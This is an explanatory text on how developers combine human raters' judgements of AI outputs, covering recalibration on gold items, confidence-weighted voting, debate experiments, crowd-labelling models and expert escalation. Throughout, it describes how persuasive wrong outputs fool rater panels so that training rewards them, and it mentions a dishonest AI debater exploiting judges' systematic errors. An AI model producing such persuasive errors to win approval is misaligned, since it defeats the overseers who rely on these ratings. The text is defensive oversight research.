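A recalibration curve fitted to one set of outputs can be badly wrong for the next. In the illustrative model, suppose the gold items have a persuasion of b = 0.5 and the developer corrects for it perfectly. A new version of the AI then produces outputs with b = 1.5. The correction removes only 0.5, so the recalibrated ratings are as misleading as uncorrected ones at b = 1, with 12 points of overconfidence and 69% of wrong outputs accepted. The developer may be worse off than without recalibration, because they now have a reason to trust the ratings.

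Gold items can also skew the curve if their error rate differs from that of real outputs. If half the gold items are wrong but only one in ten real outputs is, an output that the curve gives a 60% chance of being right actually has a 93% chance. A developer who knows both rates can correct for this by adding the difference in log-odds to α. Correcting for a difference in persuasiveness is harder, because it requires first measuring how much the new outputs fool people.

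### Panels that had read the same debate

Carro and colleagues tried both kinds of voting on human judges of AI debates. They sorted 216 people who had read the same debate in three of their experiments into 72 groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided, rather than running panels for this purpose. The votes were the judgements people made after the debate and before any discussion. The weighted version used their stated confidence without recalibrating it.

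Majority voting was right in 45 groups (62.5%) and weighted voting in 47 (65.3%). If the two rules disagreed on only two groups, weighting was right both times, which would happen by chance one time in four if it had no advantage. If they disagreed on more, the evidence for weighting is weaker still. Sorting the same people into different groups could easily have erased the lead. Weighting also led by two groups before the debate, 33 to 31, so the debate did not make confidence a better guide to whose vote to trust.

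Both rules gained 19 points from the debate, the largest improvement of any arrangement in the study, partly because they started low. Before the debate, about 48% of the people in the three experiments were right, and the majority was right in 43% of groups. Afterwards, about 59% of people were right, and the majority was right in 62.5% of groups. At that accuracy, a majority of three raters with independent errors would be right about 63% of the time, so voting seems to have added roughly the four points that theory predicts.

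The average was four points, but the results differed between people who began with a correct general belief about the technology and people who began with a false one.

| General belief before the debate | Individuals right after it | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (for groups, held by most members) | 70% | 83% | 86% |
| False (for groups, held by most members) | 44% | 42% | 44% |

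The individual figures pool everyone in the three experiments, about a third of whom were not in any group of three, and each group figure is based on 36 groups. Still, as in the arithmetic above, voting helped when most people could see the answer and made no difference when a shared misconception kept them from seeing it.

Letting people talk did not help either. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small chat groups for three to ten minutes, while a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. The share who were right was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, with seven people switching from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Mean confidence was 56 before the debate, 66 after it and 71 after the discussion. In another version, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from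 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

The students in the coin experiment also discussed their answers, and their groups were right 76.2% of the time, exactly as often as weighted voting. They were less confident than they should have been according to the calculation. The coin and chat tasks differ in many ways, but probably the most important difference is that each student had seen disks that the others hadn't, and so had new evidence to share, while the people in the chat groups had all read the same transcript. Hearing someone repeat an argument you have just read gives you no new evidence, though it may well feel like confirmation.

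Confidence that raters report after a discussion already reflects the other raters' opinions, so combining the raters' confidence counts those opinions more than once. A developer who wants raters to talk should record each rater's probability beforehand.

Seeking agreement can also make judges less accurate, as happened with some panels of AI judges in the same study. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold different beliefs, had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Outnumbered judges gave in, and those with the correct belief gave in at least as readily as those with the false one. Deliberation helped only panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. The researchers varied models and personas together, so either could be responsible, and nobody ran a similar comparison with people. According to Carro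 and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The results from AI panels fit that argument but are far from establishing it for human juries.

### When confidence follows the majority

Weighting raters' answers by confidence assumes that people who are right tend to be more confident. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that this held for general-knowledge questions that most people got right, but that on questions most people got wrong, confident answers were more often wrong. Confidence seemed to track how popular an answer was, and it tracks truth in ordinary quizzes because the popular answer is usually true.

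This is a serious problem for rules that trust the most confident person. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, studied the simplest such rule, which takes the more confident person's answer from a pair. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, reports that these artificial pairs beat their better member on questions where the majority was right, but that choosing by confidence made the pairs worse where the majority was wrong.

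With three raters, this effect can let one vote override the other two. Suppose that everyone who holds the popular view of an output is 80% sure and everyone who dissents is 65% sure. One popular vote then has a weight of 1.39 and two dissenting votes have a combined weight of 1.24, so the popular view wins whenever at least one rater holds it.

| | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
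| Plain outputs (each rater right 70% of the time) | 78% | 97% |
| Persuasive errors (each rater right 40% of the time) | 35% | 6% |
| All outputs, if a fifth are persuasive errors | 70% | 79% |

A developer who compared the two rules on overall accuracy would choose weighting. The panel would then approve 94% of persuasive errors, and training a model on its verdicts would reward the model for producing more of them. Recalibrating on gold items wouldn't reveal the problem if those items were mostly plain, because confident raters are right more often than the others on plain items.

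Koriat's questions tested general knowledge, where people already hold the misconceptions. The same reversal may not occur when a text creates the misconception, although the results with wrong answers on reading questions after RLHF suggest that it might. The British Psychological Society quotes the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who responded to the 2012 study by asking whether anything can reveal in advance that a problem will mislead the crowd. If so, it would be best to follow the least confident person on those problems. For AI outputs, unusual fluency or dense citations might be a warning, but good answers have these features too.

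### Combining ratings without an answer key

Since gold items are scarce, statisticians have looked for ways to learn whom to trust from the ratings alone. The best-known is a model that Dawid and Skene published in the late 1970s. It describes each rater by a table of error rates, giving the chance that they will enter each label when each answer is true. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, anyone who knew these tables, and how common each answer was, could calculate the most probable answer for every item. In practice both are unknown, so the method estimates answers and error rates in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used the following procedure:

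1. Use everyone's labels to estimate the most likely answer for each item.
2. Treat those answers as true and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results settle or a fixed number of rounds is over.

This model works well for finding raters who click at random, because their answers agree with nobody's. But it assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' errors are independent given the true answer (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). A persuasive output violates both assumptions because it makes raters less accurate than usual and makes their errors coincide.

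The ordinary and careful raters compared earlier differ only on persuasive wrong answers, which make up a quarter of the items. The ordinary rater judges 30% of these correctly and the careful one 80%. If a panel has one careful rater and nine ordinary ones, and the majority of the nine settles the first-round answers, those answers will be wrong on about 90% of the persuasive items. Measured against them, an ordinary rater appears to be 85% accurate and the careful one 74%, while the true figures are 75% and 87.5%. In log-odds, the careful rater's vote should have a weight of 1.95 and an ordinary rater's 1.10, but the procedure assigns them 1.05 and 1.73. Later rounds start from these weights, so they are unlikely to correct the mistake. Fixing the answers to some gold items in advance can help, provided some of those items are persuasive wrong answers.

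Another approach aims to find the correct answer when only a minority knows it. In the "surprisingly popular" method, which Prelec and colleagues introduced in 2017, people give their own answer and estimate how many others will give the same one. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* gives the example of asking whether Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada. Most people wrongly think it is, and those who know better often expect most people to get it wrong.

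The method could be applied to an AI answer that cites a study that doesn't exist. In a large group of raters, 40% reject the answer because they notice the false citation, but they expect only 30% of raters to reject it. The other 60% see nothing wrong and expect 15% to reject it. The average prediction is 21%. Because the actual share is higher, at 40%, the method selects "wrong" even though most raters approved the answer.

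The method assumes that people who are right predict others' answers better than people who are wrong. This is plausible for a rater who has caught a well-hidden error. It is less plausible for a rater who rejects a correct but surprising answer and expects others to miss the supposed error. Such raters would make a false rejection look surprisingly popular in the same way. The method also needs more raters than most developers pay for. With three raters, a single rejection makes up 33% of the verdicts and overturns the majority whenever the raters expected a smaller share. Researchers have mostly used the method on factual questions, which is encouraging, but none of the experiments on AI outputs described here asked raters to predict each other's verdicts.

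Extremizing pushes a combined probability away from 50%, which changes the confidence but usually not the verdict. When several people each have part of the evidence, the average of their probabilities is too cautious because it doesn't add their separate evidence together. In one scenario used by Meyen and colleagues, three students saw separate evidence that justified confidences of 87%, 70% and 62%. The average is 73%, but someone who had seen all the evidence should have been 96% sure. To extremize, a developer multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above 1. For three raters, a factor of 3 gives the sum of their log-odds.

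The right extremizing factor depends on how much evidence raters share and how overconfident they are. If three people have read the same argument and are each 80% sure of its wrong conclusion, a factor of 2 raises their combined confidence to 94%. For such panels the factor should probably be close to 1, or below 1 if the raters are overconfident. A developer can choose the factor by fitting the recalibration curve to averaged log-odds on gold items, because β then serves as the factor. A factor from a forecasting study would be a poor substitute, because forecasters often find their own information.

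### Sending doubtful cases to experts

Developers who can't afford an expert for every output can use raters' confidence to decide which ones an expert should see. The saving can be large, but the expert never sees the outputs that raters misjudge with confidence.

The threshold results from Carro and colleagues, described earlier, give an idea of how much confidence helps in choosing which judgements to send to an expert. Suppose a developer had kept only the judgements with a confidence of at least 85 and sent the other 72% to an expert who never makes mistakes. The expert would have seen 82% of the errors, and the rest would have made up about 7% of all judgements. Sending the same number of judgements at random would have caught about 72% of the errors, so selecting by confidence was better than chance, but not by much for a scheme that sends experts nearly three-quarters of the work.

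Developers could also use disagreement between raters, which doesn't depend on how they use a confidence scale. With three raters, a developer could send an expert every output that doesn't get a unanimous verdict. When each rater has a 40% chance of catching a persuasive error, they disagree about 72% of such errors and unanimously approve 22%. If the model improves until each rater catches only 10%, they disagree about 27% and approve 73%. The expert therefore sees fewer of these errors as they become more convincing, while the raters' rising agreement makes their task look easier.

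A developer can partly remedy this by sending experts a random sample of the verdicts that no rater doubted. Suppose the experts recheck 100 of 1,000 confident approvals and find 12 errors where the developer expected 5. If the developer's estimate were right, 12 or more errors would turn up in fewer than one in 200 such samples. Rechecking corrects only the sampled verdicts, so about 100 errors would remain among the other 900. But it measures the error rate among confident verdicts, which escalating only the doubtful ones cannot do. The rechecked outputs also become gold items from the current model, which the developer can use to refit the recalibration curve. The experts should judge the outputs without seeing the raters' verdicts, since people who saw an AI fact-checker's wrong verdicts tended to follow them, and experts may do the same with a unanimous panel.
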